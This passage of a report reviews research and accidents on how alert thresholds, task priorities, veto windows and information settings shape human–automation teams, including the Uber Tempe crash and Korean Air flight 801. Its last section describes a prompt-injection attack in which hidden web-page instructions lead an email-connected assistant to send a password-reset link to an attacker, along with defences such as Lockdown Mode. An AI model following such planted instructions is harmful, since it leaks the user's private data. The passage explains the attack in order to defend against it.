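*An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000) supports this conclusion with a simulator experiment on overtaking. Drivers earned money for safe passing decisions while a system warned them about gaps that were too short. With the threshold that was best for the machine alone, the system missed no dangerous gaps but gave frequent false alarms. With the threshold that was best for driver and machine together, it missed some dangerous gaps but gave no false alarms, and drivers performed best. Drivers still did better with the machine-only threshold than with no warnings, although four of the ten sometimes ignored a warning and made a risky attempt to pass. Because the better threshold produced no false alarms, the experiment does not show how many a driver would tolerate.

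Other evidence favours lower thresholds. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) asked student pilots to keep a cursor on target, a task similar to flying, while an alert helped them watch for approaching aircraft. In one experiment, the alert made ten false alarms and ten misses per 80 aircraft. In another, it had a lower threshold and made 16 false alarms and four misses. Pilots complied less with the lower-threshold alert, but they detected conflicts more accurately and kept the cursor on target better.

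Wickens and Colcombe explain the tradeoff by distinguishing compliance, which is responding when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work when there is no alert. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, but an alert that rarely misses anything lets people stop checking the traffic display. This benefit may be smaller outside the laboratory. More than half of the aircraft in the experiments were on a conflicting course, so the lower-threshold alert was still right 72% of the time, compared with 78% for the higher-threshold alert. Pilots might have reacted very differently to an alert that was right 21% of the time.

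People who distrust an alarm sometimes check for themselves instead of ignoring it. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) let 72 students look at a blurry picture for one second, with advice from an imperfect system on whether it contained the digit 3. Students could give up two points to look again. They gained ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. When Wiczorek and Meyer described the task as cancer screening, students whose system gave many false alarms often looked again, whether or not it had reported a target. When the task was described as sorting tissue types, students with the same system rarely looked again.

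The extra checks suggest that false alarms can undermine reliance as well as compliance. When they do, the operator loses time on every case, including those with no alert. However, the system with many false alarms was also less accurate overall than the balanced one, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a lower threshold.

A low threshold makes more sense when checking is quick and reliable. If a glance at a camera could dismiss a false alarm in the factory, at a fifth of the cost of an inspection, the best threshold would fall from 0.97 to about 0.17. The best setting for a team may therefore be above or below the best setting for the machine alone, depending on what the person does with an alert.

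People also have thresholds for how much evidence they need before they act, and a machine's advice can shift them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with designs that help people weigh hypotheses. Overall accuracy was similar, but people required less evidence when the AI recommended an answer. With the other designs, they required about as much as they did without AI. An alerting system may therefore change the operator thresholds that a designer measured before introducing it.

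### Whether people find a good setting

The earliest evidence on user-set thresholds is fairly encouraging. In a 1998 experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, some people adjusted a warning threshold themselves, while for others a computer kept it at the optimum. Botzer and colleagues report that the two groups performed almost equally well, even though about 30% of people's adjustments went in the wrong direction. Both findings can be true if most of the wrong adjustments were small, since performance changes little near the best threshold.

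Botzer and colleagues ran two experiments on a simpler task. Participants acted as quality inspectors, and their only evidence was a red or green signal from the system. The best threshold for the machine was therefore also the best for the team.

In the first experiment, 72 industrial engineering students set thresholds for batches of 40 products and could revise them after every ten. Faults affected 15% of the products in some batches and 85% in others. Students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, or the other way round. Everyone knew these figures. One group had no further information, another saw the hit and false-alarm rates for each threshold they considered, and a third saw the predictive values.

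Participants generally moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". Botzer and colleagues measured the moves as changes in the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. When the costs changed, the best threshold moved by about 1.7, but participants moved theirs by less than 0.5. When the share of faulty products changed, the best threshold moved by about 3.5. Students who saw predictive values moved theirs by about 3.6, while those who saw hit and false-alarm rates moved theirs by only about 1.2.

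Predictive values also led to better scores. Students who saw them lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for those who saw hit and false-alarm rates and 11.8 for those with no extra information. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically significant.

The second experiment, with 57 students, tested more directly whether people respond to fault frequency or to costs. Botzer and colleagues started from one combination of the two and changed either the frequency or the costs, so that each change called for the same threshold shift of about 2.6. Students who saw predictive values moved the threshold by 2.9 when the frequency changed but by only 0.9 when the costs changed. Students who saw hit and false-alarm rates moved it by 0.8–0.9 in both cases.

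Students' explanations help make sense of this. Many said they looked for a threshold at which the system would be about 95% right about one kind of case and about 85% right about the other. This rule works well enough when the frequency of faults largely determines the best threshold, but badly when costs matter a lot, because a good threshold may then have a low predictive value. If the factory technician insisted that 80% of alerts be correct, the threshold would have to rise to 2.75, where the monitor catches only 11 of the 50 faults and the cost is 776.

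Botzer and colleagues expected this problem to get worse for very rare faults, where the students' rule would produce extremely high thresholds and very few detections. The students had all taken statistics courses, where 95% is a familiar standard, so other people might aim for different figures. Even so, the experiments are good evidence that people give too little weight to costs, since the costs were on the screen and there was no time limit.

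Nobody displays these figures outside the laboratory. Meyer and Sheridan (2017) write in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that users have trouble working out the right threshold, particularly because they react strongly to false alarms, and that they also have trouble collecting the information they would need.

The vibration monitor illustrates both obstacles. Suppose the technician covers 100 machines in a week. At the best threshold, they can expect about 20 alerts, of which 16 are false, and perhaps one miss. The false alarms lead to 16 wasted trips, while the technician may not discover the miss until a bearing fails months later. At a threshold of 2.0, they would get about five alerts, two of them false, and two or three misses. They would need many weeks to notice the extra failures, and even longer to connect them to the threshold.

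Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating thresholds and setting them automatically where possible. This is sound advice for a factory with good records, but someone still has to estimate how often faults occur and what each outcome costs. The calculation must also allow for how the operator will respond.

### When the best threshold depends on the operator

How operators respond to alerts depends partly on their ability. Novice drivers, for example, overlook more hazards, so they might benefit from a collision warning with a low threshold. But they might also brake dangerously at a false alarm, which is a reason to set the threshold high. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, use this example to argue that designers need to test each system with its intended users.

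In their own experiment, 47 people used a simulated spell-checker to edit two easy and two difficult passages. They edited one passage of each difficulty at a sensitive setting and the other at a more selective setting. The sensitive setting highlighted more of the real misspellings but also more correct words. The spell-checker made the same total number of mistakes at both settings.

On average, the setting made little difference. People left 6.8 errors in easy passages with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the selective one. In difficult passages, they left 11.6 and 12.0, respectively. But in easy passages, better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while weaker editors did better with the selective one. In difficult passages, weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the choice hardly affected the better editors.

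Participants could not reliably tell which setting suited them. Among the 35 who preferred one, those who spelled better in a separate dictation test were no more likely to choose well, and neither were those with the most to gain. This sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to choose, and participants received no feedback on their results.

The evidence that the best threshold varies with ability is also weaker than a reader might assume from the 30% figure. Gadala and colleagues tested for a simple interaction between ability and threshold in eight ways, and only one result was significant. The evidence that the best threshold depends on ability and difficulty together is stronger, since three of four tests were significant and the fourth fell just short of significance. The experiment does show that a negligible average difference between two thresholds can hide large differences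 in opposite directions.

Letting people choose the threshold can still have benefits. In *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019), people protecting a simulated computer system had either a fixed low threshold or one they could choose. Those with a choice reported more trust and less workload. They also complied with more alarms, which led to better performance. They tended to choose high thresholds, and those more willing to take financial risks chose higher ones.

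The choice itself may not have improved performance. People who could choose their threshold usually had a higher one and so got fewer false alarms, which could explain their better compliance. A comparison group with a fixed high threshold would have separated the two explanations. Wiczorek and Zirk recommend adjustable thresholds for less safety-critical uses such as computer security, which seems about right given their evidence.

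### Thresholds in recent medical and AI tools

Professionals who work with AI also tend to want higher thresholds, but they don't necessarily want to set the thresholds themselves. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep-medicine practitioners used software that marks brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. The software had a low threshold because its designers considered misses worse than false alarms. Four practitioners wanted a higher threshold, one wanted a lower one and three were satisfied. Six of the eight opposed a slider that would let users adjust the threshold, and Kraft and colleagues suggest offering two or three tested presets instead.

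Those who wanted a higher threshold mostly wanted to save time. One would rather add a few "forgotten" events by hand than delete many false ones. This assumes that the practitioner would notice what the software left out. Working alone, the practitioners found an average of 58 of 160 reference events, while the software found 130 and incorrectly marked 80 others. The reference came from a single expert whose scoring had also trained the software, so some of these "misses" may be legitimate disagreements. Even so, the practitioners seem overconfident that they could fill the gaps.

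A low threshold also changed how one practitioner worked. In the last phase of the study, this person checked only the events that the software suggested and finished in five minutes, compared with a median of 18. If someone raised the threshold for a user like this, nobody would be looking for the events that the software no longer suggested.

In systems based on large language models, the threshold may be a written instruction instead of a number. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a Kenyan primary-care provider, and gives a green, yellow or red response. In live testing, the tool's usability depended heavily on where the boundaries between these colours lay. Penda set them by explaining in the prompt, with examples, which problems deserved a red alert. This gives designers finer control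 than a single number would, but it makes the effects of a change harder to predict because there is no scale for measuring how far the threshold has moved.

The same paper reports that a threshold set too low is immediately obvious, and that clinicians may then start to ignore the alerts. A threshold set too high is not as obvious, so testing that stops when users no longer complain is likely to leave the threshold too high.

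Patients with diabetes and their families often set the thresholds themselves on continuous glucose monitors, which sound an alarm when blood sugar is too low or too high. *Glucose alarms approach with flash glucose monitoring system* (2025), a review, reports that some thresholds produce so many alarms that people respond to them less effectively. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (2025), which reviews the problem in children and adolescents, recommends individual thresholds that can vary with the time of day, exercise and illness. It describes setting a threshold as a choice between risk and nuisance. For someone who cannot feel that their blood sugar is dangerously low, even an alarm that requires no treatment may be valuable.

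Glucose monitors are a relatively strong case for user control because a parent knows, and the manufacturer does not, when a child is about to play football or has a fever. But these situations often change how serious a miss or a false alarm would be, and the students in the experiments by Botzer and colleagues adjusted least for that factor. A parent may well be right to lower the threshold for the night, but may not lower it enough.

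Showing people some of what a system has held back can help them choose a threshold. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built an assistant that follows a user's screen, speech and clicks, and either stays silent, asks whether to help or helps directly. Sixteen people used it to explore a public dashboard, reviewed a log of its decisions and then chose how far it could intervene. The log included some of the times the assistant had stayed silent, with its reasons, which helped participants understand those decisions and sometimes disagree with them. Some participants left all the assistant's inputs on but allowed it only to ask or stay silent.

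These modes are only loosely comparable to a numerical threshold, and Khan and colleagues did not test whether people chose settings that improved their work. But a similar log could help with the problem of missing information that Meyer and Sheridan describe. Each month, the factory technician could inspect a few randomly chosen machines with readings below the threshold and estimate how many faults the monitor was missing before deciding whether to raise the threshold.

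## Setting priorities and response times

A threshold determines which cases reach the operator. When several arrive together, a priority setting determines which comes first, and a response-time setting sets how long the others can wait. The last two settings often have separate controls, but a badly chosen value for one can cancel the effect of the other.

### From weights to a schedule

A planner is software that assigns tasks to vehicles and schedules them. It compares possible schedules by a single weighted score, called an objective function, much as MOSAIC's robots score single objectives.

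Suppose a drone over the flooded town has two tasks. Checking a stranded car takes four minutes, and searching a school takes ten. For each possible order, the planner multiplies each task's finishing time by its weight, adds the results and picks the order with the lower total. The car has a weight of 1.

| Weight of the school | Total if the car comes first | Total if the school comes first |
|---|---|---|
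| 2 | 1 × 4 + 2 × 14 = 32 | 2 × 10 + 1 × 14 = 34 |
| 3 | 1 × 4 + 3 × 14 = 46 | 3 × 10 + 1 × 14 = 44 |

When the school's weight is 2, the drone checks the car first and finishes with it after 4 minutes. At a weight of 3, the drone searches the school first and finishes with the car after 14 minutes. The order changes at a weight of 2.5, so an operator who had earlier raised the weight from 1 to 2 would have seen no effect and might have concluded that the control did little.

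Weights set the order of tasks but don't limit how long a task can wait. If another ten-minute task with a weight of 3 appears each time the drone finishes one, the drone never reaches the car, although the operator only meant to put the car second. A rule that no task may wait more than thirty minutes would send the drone to the car after three of the ten-minute tasks. But if the limit were very short, such as two minutes, almost every task would be overdue before the drone was free, and a planner that takes overdue tasks in order of age would ignore the weights.

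With several vehicles, the planner also has to divide the tasks among them. OPS-USERS, a simulator used in several Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiments on these settings, does this through a kind of auction. Software on each vehicle selects the tasks that would add most to the score of that vehicle's plan and bids the amount each would add. The vehicles exchange bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. These steps repeat until no two vehicles have the same task. The operator cannot assign a task to a particular vehicle. Changing a weight changes the bids, which may also move tasks between vehicles the operator was not thinking about.

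### When operators set the goals

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) tested whether operators benefit from changing a planner's goals during a mission. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles, one of them armed. The vehicles searched for ten hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The operator had to identify each target and approve every weapon launch.

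Clare and colleagues gave ten participants a planner with fixed goals. Another ten could select one of five goals at a time: covering the area, carrying out search tasks that the operator had created, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The remaining ten could select any combination. Selected goals had a weight of 1, and unselected goals had a weight of 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected. Clare and colleagues offered no intermediate weights because people who adjust a number from a starting value tend to move it too little, as the students in the threshold experiments by Botzer and colleagues did.

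Each participant ran two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. In the second type, the main goal was first to cover ground, then to search particular areas, then to track targets, and finally to destroy the hostile ones.

The three groups performed about equally well overall, but the ability to set goals helped when the orders stressed a single goal. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding new targets was the top priority, people who could select only one goal found more targets than either of the other groups.

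However, three people in the single-goal group also destroyed a hostile target while the orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. The planner scheduled such attacks only while that goal was selected, and each launch needed approval, so these operators must have made at least two mistakes. Frequent switching may have contributed. The single-goal group had to switch goals to get everything done, and did so about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 times for people who could combine goals. Each switch is an opportunity for error. Three people are too few to establish this, though, and the cause could also be poor training or a confusing design.

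Setting goals did not noticeably add to the workload. All three groups were busy for about the same share of the time and rated their workload similarly. People who could combine goals answered some messages faster than those with fixed goals and tended to know more about the state of the mission. They also rated their performance and confidence highest, but they achieved no more than the others, so these ratings are evidence only that people like this kind of control.

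Selecting a goal may have effects that its name doesn't suggest. When an operator prioritized covering the area, the vehicles ignored the search tasks that the operator had created and stopped actively tracking known targets. One participant who could combine goals complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

The official score can also leave out something that operators care about. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six people planned drone missions and were told to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the time. A version without adjustable weights produced the best plans by those two measures, but the participants had also considered other factors, such as risk. Their adjustments lowered the score, yet a commander might have preferred the safer plans. An experiment that scores only the designer's goals cannot show whether operators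 chose badly or wanted something different.

### Veto windows

Response-time settings take at least three forms. A delay before action makes the machine wait for a fixed period, perhaps to check that a detection persists. A veto window is the time a person has to object before the machine acts, as at level 6 of Sheridan's scale. A replanning interval sets how often the system prompts the operator to consider a new plan.

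A veto window must give the operator time to notice the countdown, finish what they are doing, check the facts and object, but it must also end while the action is still worth taking. If a rescue drone's operator needs forty seconds to check a sighting and the swimmer can stay afloat for only thirty, no window meets both conditions. The team must then either let the drone drop its flotation device unchecked or accept that some devices will arrive too late.

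*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) tested a veto window of up to thirty seconds. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated armed drones in two half-hour missions. At three of the four automation levels, the operator gave every command to arm and fire. At the highest level, the software armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it. From time to time, a message with a sound alert removed a target from the list, and the operator had to make sure no drone fired on it.

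The executive summary reports that the veto level led to the best performance on several measures but also to more wrongly destroyed targets. The evidence that it increased these errors is weak. Participants destroyed only eight wrong targets in the whole experiment, with three people at each level, and the difference between levels was not significant. People at the most manual level also seemed to make more of these errors than those at the two levels in between.

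The workload results are more informative. On average, people with a veto answered messages about as slowly as people at the most manual level, even though the software armed and fired for them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people with a veto had to work harder mentally to keep track of a mission they were no longer carrying out themselves. A veto may therefore save the operator less attention than one would expect from the number of automated actions.

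### How often to ask for a new plan

An automated planner can produce a new schedule within seconds, much faster than a person can evaluate one. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) examined how often to prompt operators to compare a new schedule with the current one. The system prompted them every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and they could also replan whenever they liked.

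Frequent prompts increased workload and worsened overall performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own also did worse than those who worked with the planner. This second finding is harder to interpret because people with video-game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner. Those who cooperated may have done better partly because they were more skilled at this kind of task.

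*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) reports a follow-up experiment in which 29 people chose the interval between prompts. They could set a dial to any value from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. Each person ran three 15-minute missions, with starting intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds.

Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, most often when the interval started at 120 seconds. The starting value still strongly influenced the interval, much as a default automation level would. The median interval over a mission was 30 seconds when it started at 30, 45 when it started at 45, and 93 when it started at 120. But the prompts affected behaviour less than these figures suggest. On average, operators opened the planning screen about equally often whatever the starting interval, so they seem to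 have had their own preferred pace.

When the interval started at 30 seconds, operators found fewer targets and tracked them for less of the time. When it started at 45 seconds, they destroyed more hostile targets than in the other two conditions. It isn't clear why, since the average interval operators set did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance, and they replanned about equally often in all three conditions. Perhaps the extra alerts distracted operators even when they did not act on them.

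The dial does seem to have helped with workload, which had differed between the fixed intervals but did not differ between the starting intervals. Clare and colleagues conclude that operators regulated their own workload. This is plausible, but it depends on comparing two separate experiments, and the dial did not improve performance overall.

*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. If so, an operator who replans more often to keep up with events may also affect which goals the team achieves, even without changing any weights.

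### Late answers and missing answers

Every request to a person also needs a rule for what happens if nobody replies. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* describes one for Drone Response, the system of emergency drones. If a drone's detection of a possible victim has a low reliability score, the drone asks the operator to check the video and confirm or reject the sighting. If the operator doesn't answer within the waiting period, the system logs a "human failure to respond" and responsibility returns to the drone.

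The drone then has to act on the same doubtful detection that prompted the request. The wait may have used up valuable time without making the sighting any more certain. The drone either keeps tracking the object or resumes its search, depending on how the designers programmed it. The log entry is also misleading if the operator was busy with a request from another drone.

Priority settings can also cause missing answers. Drone Response always displays alerts that its users have marked as essential. It ranks the others from 1 to 5 and shows them only if the total on display stays within a set maximum. If someone gave requests for help a low rank, one could expire before the operator saw it, and the log would record a human failure even though the setting caused it.

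A late answer can be worse than none if it refers to a situation that no longer exists. The same paper warns that static snapshots become stale within seconds or less, and that people may plan on old data or intervene after the machine has acted. For example, if a river carries a swimmer at 1.5 metres per second and the operator takes twenty seconds to confirm a sighting in a still picture, the swimmer will be thirty metres downstream by then. A longer waiting period would produce more answers, but more of them would be out of date. The paper therefore recommends views that update continuously and controls that switch off when an action is no longer possible.

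Automation may undo an operator's response, even a prompt one. In the paper's example, reflections from a river cause a drone's sensors to misread its altitude, which triggers an automatic landing. The operator orders the drone to climb, but it starts to land again once the software retakes control. Because the software reacts faster than the operator, it is likely to keep overriding the operator's commands. One simple remedy is to detect the repeated cycle and suspend the drone's autonomy until the operator restores it.

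### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and camera footage in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

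| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | The safety driver looks back at the road |
| 0.02 | The safety driver begins to steer left |
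| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

Three choices by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which developed the system, limited what the car could do in those last 1.2 seconds. One was to have the software suppress any emergency response for one second after detecting an emergency, in order to limit false alarms. This delay left only about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had also ruled out emergency braking when it could only make a crash less severe. If the software could no longer avoid a collision within its normal braking limits, Uber relied on the safety driver to act. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, quoted in Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018), Uber disabled emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The concern was reasonable because unnecessary hard braking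 can be dangerous in traffic, but Uber put it ahead of reducing the force of an unavoidable crash.

Uber had set the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking to turn off while its own software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection, because Uber had not replaced all of their functions.

At 39 mph, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. By a rough calculation, if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 20 mph. With a one-second delay, the brakes would not have started to slow the car before the impact. But removing the delay would not have been enough, because the software would still not have braked hard for a crash it could no longer avoid.

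The safety driver was therefore the only remaining protection. A driver who looked up when the software detected the emergency would have had 1.2 seconds to understand the situation and respond. To be useful, the driver had to notice the pedestrian before the software detected the emergency, which meant watching the road continuously while the car drove itself. At the time of the crash, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on an established test route.

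The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its drivers poorly and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely checked after trips whether drivers had been paying attention, though it had the means to do so.

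These findings are compatible. The driver could have prevented the crash, but Uber had chosen settings that were safe only if she never looked away for long, and it had done little to make sure she kept watching the road. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available during automated driving, put a second operator back in the car, and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

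## Setting what information is shown or used

Information scope, the last of the five kinds of setting, covers what the machine may take in, what it may act on or warn about, and what it shows the operator. Narrowing each one too far causes a different kind of failure.

Suppose a drone over the flooded town passes a roof where a woman is sheltering under a tarpaulin. The ordinary camera records only the tarpaulin, but the thermal camera can pick up her body heat.

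If the operator has switched off the thermal camera to save battery, the machine records no trace of the woman, and nobody will find her by going through the pictures later.

If the camera is on but the operator has excluded that district from alerts, perhaps because rescue workers there kept triggering them, the software detects the woman with a confidence of 0.9 but sends no alert, although anyone who checked the recordings would find her.

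If the alert does go out but the operator has taken the thermal picture off the screen to make room for the map, they look at only the ordinary picture, see a tarpaulin and reject the report. The thermal picture is one click away, but they have no particular reason to look for it.

Lowering the alert threshold would not help in any of these cases, not even the second, because excluding a district filters out every detection there, however strong.

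### How much the operator sees

A system's transparency is how much of its reasoning it displays. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use automated advice more accurately when they can choose the level of transparency.

In each of 150 simulated missions, students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on three factors with different weights (travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle) and on conditions such as rain along the route. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 80% of the time.

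At the low level of transparency, the screen showed how heavily the software weighted time, fuel and discovery. At the high level, it also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each, with bar graphs of the conditions it had included and the size of each adjustment. The software's mistakes came from leaving out a condition or miscalculating its effect, so an attentive student could find them on the graphs. For example, a rain symbol on a vehicle's route but not on its graph meant the software had left out the rain.

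Each student completed 50 missions at the low level, 50 at the high level and 50 where they could choose the level. In the first experiment, 73 students previewed each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before they chose. They asked for high transparency on only 39% of missions, although it appeared without delay. They chose it more often for missions they expected to be hard (rated 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the others). But they chose it about as often for low-risk missions (37%) as for high-risk ones (40%), even though a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. The students who set thresholds in Botzer and colleagues' study also responded too weakly to the cost of errors.

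In the second experiment, 88 other students had low transparency by default in the missions with a choice, and could click for more at any time. They did so on 43% of missions. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never asked for more.

Letting students choose how much of the software's reasoning to see did not improve accuracy over fixed high or low transparency in either experiment. The choice raised perceived workload in the first experiment but not in the second. In the second, students also trusted the software more with a choice than with low transparency. In the first experiment, they accepted good advice 92% of the time with high transparency, 91% with a choice and 88% with low transparency. Seeing more of the reasoning did not make them better at rejecting bad advice, so it mainly made them more willing to agree with the software.

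The first experiment is a weak test of choice because students had little to gain by selecting high transparency, which did not improve overall accuracy even when it was fixed. The second was closer in design to the research group's earlier work. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments on this kind of task and found that fixed high transparency led to faster, more accurate decisions and lower perceived workload. The accuracy gain again came from accepting good advice, not from rejecting bad advice.

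Tatasciore and colleagues could also have missed a small benefit of choice. They recruited enough students to detect a difference between the two fixed levels, but if the extra information helps only while it is on the screen, people who request it on 40% of missions will get less than half the benefit, unless they pick the missions where it matters most. The participants were novices who were still improving, and experts might choose better.

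The results give designers some reason to show useful information by default instead of waiting for operators to ask, but not to show everything a system could display. In an earlier experiment with such a task, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), higher transparency helped, but displaying the software's confidence in its advice did not.

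### Korean Air flight 801

Early on 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 crashed into high ground about three miles southwest of Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps and stay above a minimum altitude at each one. The captain went below these minimums too early.

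Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which is designed to catch this error. The system compares the altitude that an aircraft transmits with a safe minimum for its position. If the aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the system alerts an air traffic controller with a sound and a message on the radar screen, and the controller can warn the crew.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) installed the system at Guam in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), new software restricted the warnings from February 1995 to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles away. The share of the original area that still had warnings was

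(55² − 54²) / 55² = 109 / 3,025, or about 3.6%

Controllers could still see aircraft and their altitudes in the other 96%, but no aircraft there could set off the alarm, however low it flew.

FAA representatives told investigators that the FAA's Guam radar facility had requested this change to reduce nuisance warnings and that the regional office had approved it. The FAA's Technical Center then modified the software. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) adds that staff at all three places reportedly agreed on the change as a temporary measure until they found a better solution, but that the agreement is undocumented. The restriction was still in force two and a half years after it took effect.

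FAA quality assurance staff noted the restriction in July 1995, but only as an "informational" item that required no action, because the FAA had no established policy on operating these systems. Their next report on the facility, in April 1997, did not mention it. The radar controller on duty that night, Kurt Mayo, had moved to Guam in September 1995, so the restriction had been in place for as long as he had worked there. At the NTSB hearing in March 1998, he testified that he had not known about the restriction.

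A simulation with the original settings showed that the system would have alerted Mayo 64 seconds before the impact. By then the crew had switched to the control tower's radio frequency, and the tower had no working radar display. Mayo would have had to call the tower, and the tower controller would then have had to warn the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for both calls and for the crew to avoid the crash.

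The margin was narrower than this figure, because Mayo was on the line to another air traffic centre from 72 to 56 seconds before the impact and the alarm would have sounded during that call. But he would still have had almost a minute after finishing it, so the NTSB's conclusion is reasonable.

The NTSB named the flight crew's errors as the probable cause. The captain had not adequately briefed or flown the approach, and the first officer and flight engineer had not effectively monitored him. It said the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to these failures, and the FAA's deliberate restriction and poor management of the warning system contributed to the accident. It also criticised Mayo, who was still responsible for monitoring the flight and could have seen on his radar screen that it was too low. A separate warning system on his long-range radar flashed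 a silent message about six seconds before impact, but he did not notice it.

The FAA restored full coverage 17 days after the crash, once it had adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers still had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, which is irritating but hardly a reason to give up warnings around an airport with high ground under the approach. If similar adjustments were possible in 1993, when the FAA prepared the restriction, it could have dealt with the nuisance alarms much less drastically.

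The FAA also had reason to know that such exclusions were dangerous. In 1989, an airliner struck transmission cables near Kansas City in an area that had been excluded from the local system's alerts, again to limit false ones. The NTSB recommended keeping these areas as small as possible, and by October 1993 the FAA had issued guidance saying so. Guam's restriction took effect 16 months later. After the Guam crash, test flights at 23 sites found another excluded area, at Florence, South Carolina, that the FAA had not known about.

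Records can show whether a system gave no warning or gave one that people missed. At Guam, the restricted system logged no alerts for flight 801. When a small aircraft crashed in Maryland in October 1996, the data showed four alerts, but the controllers did not recall seeing or hearing any. An NTSB investigator later found that someone had covered the radar room's only alarm speaker with heavy paper.

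### What an AI agent may use

Users can often decide which data an AI agent reads, which tools it uses and whether it can reach the internet. Wider access lets the agent do more but also exposes data to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Suppose a user connects an assistant to their email and asks it to summarise a web page. The page contains hidden instructions from an attacker to find a password-reset link in the user's inbox and add it to the address of another website. If the assistant opens that address, the attacker's server receives the link.

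Willison (2026) calls the combination behind such attacks the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He explains that removing any one of them prevents the theft. A user who considers each permission separately can therefore easily misjudge the risk. Web access may be harmless until the user also connects their email, which may look harmless on its own.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes settings that narrow or widen this access. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June, mainly blocks routes by which data could leave. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off file downloads and agent mode. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, developers can widen access by turning on an internet connection, for example so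 the agent can look up documentation. They can restrict the connection to a list of approved sites, and an "Elevated Risk" label on the settings screen explains what the change involves.

With narrower access, search results may be limited, unavailable or out of date, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. Someone who asks for flood warnings in this mode might get yesterday's. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat when they need current information, but this restores the risk for that chat. The mode does not affect Codex's internet access, so someone who also uses Codex has to check a second setting.

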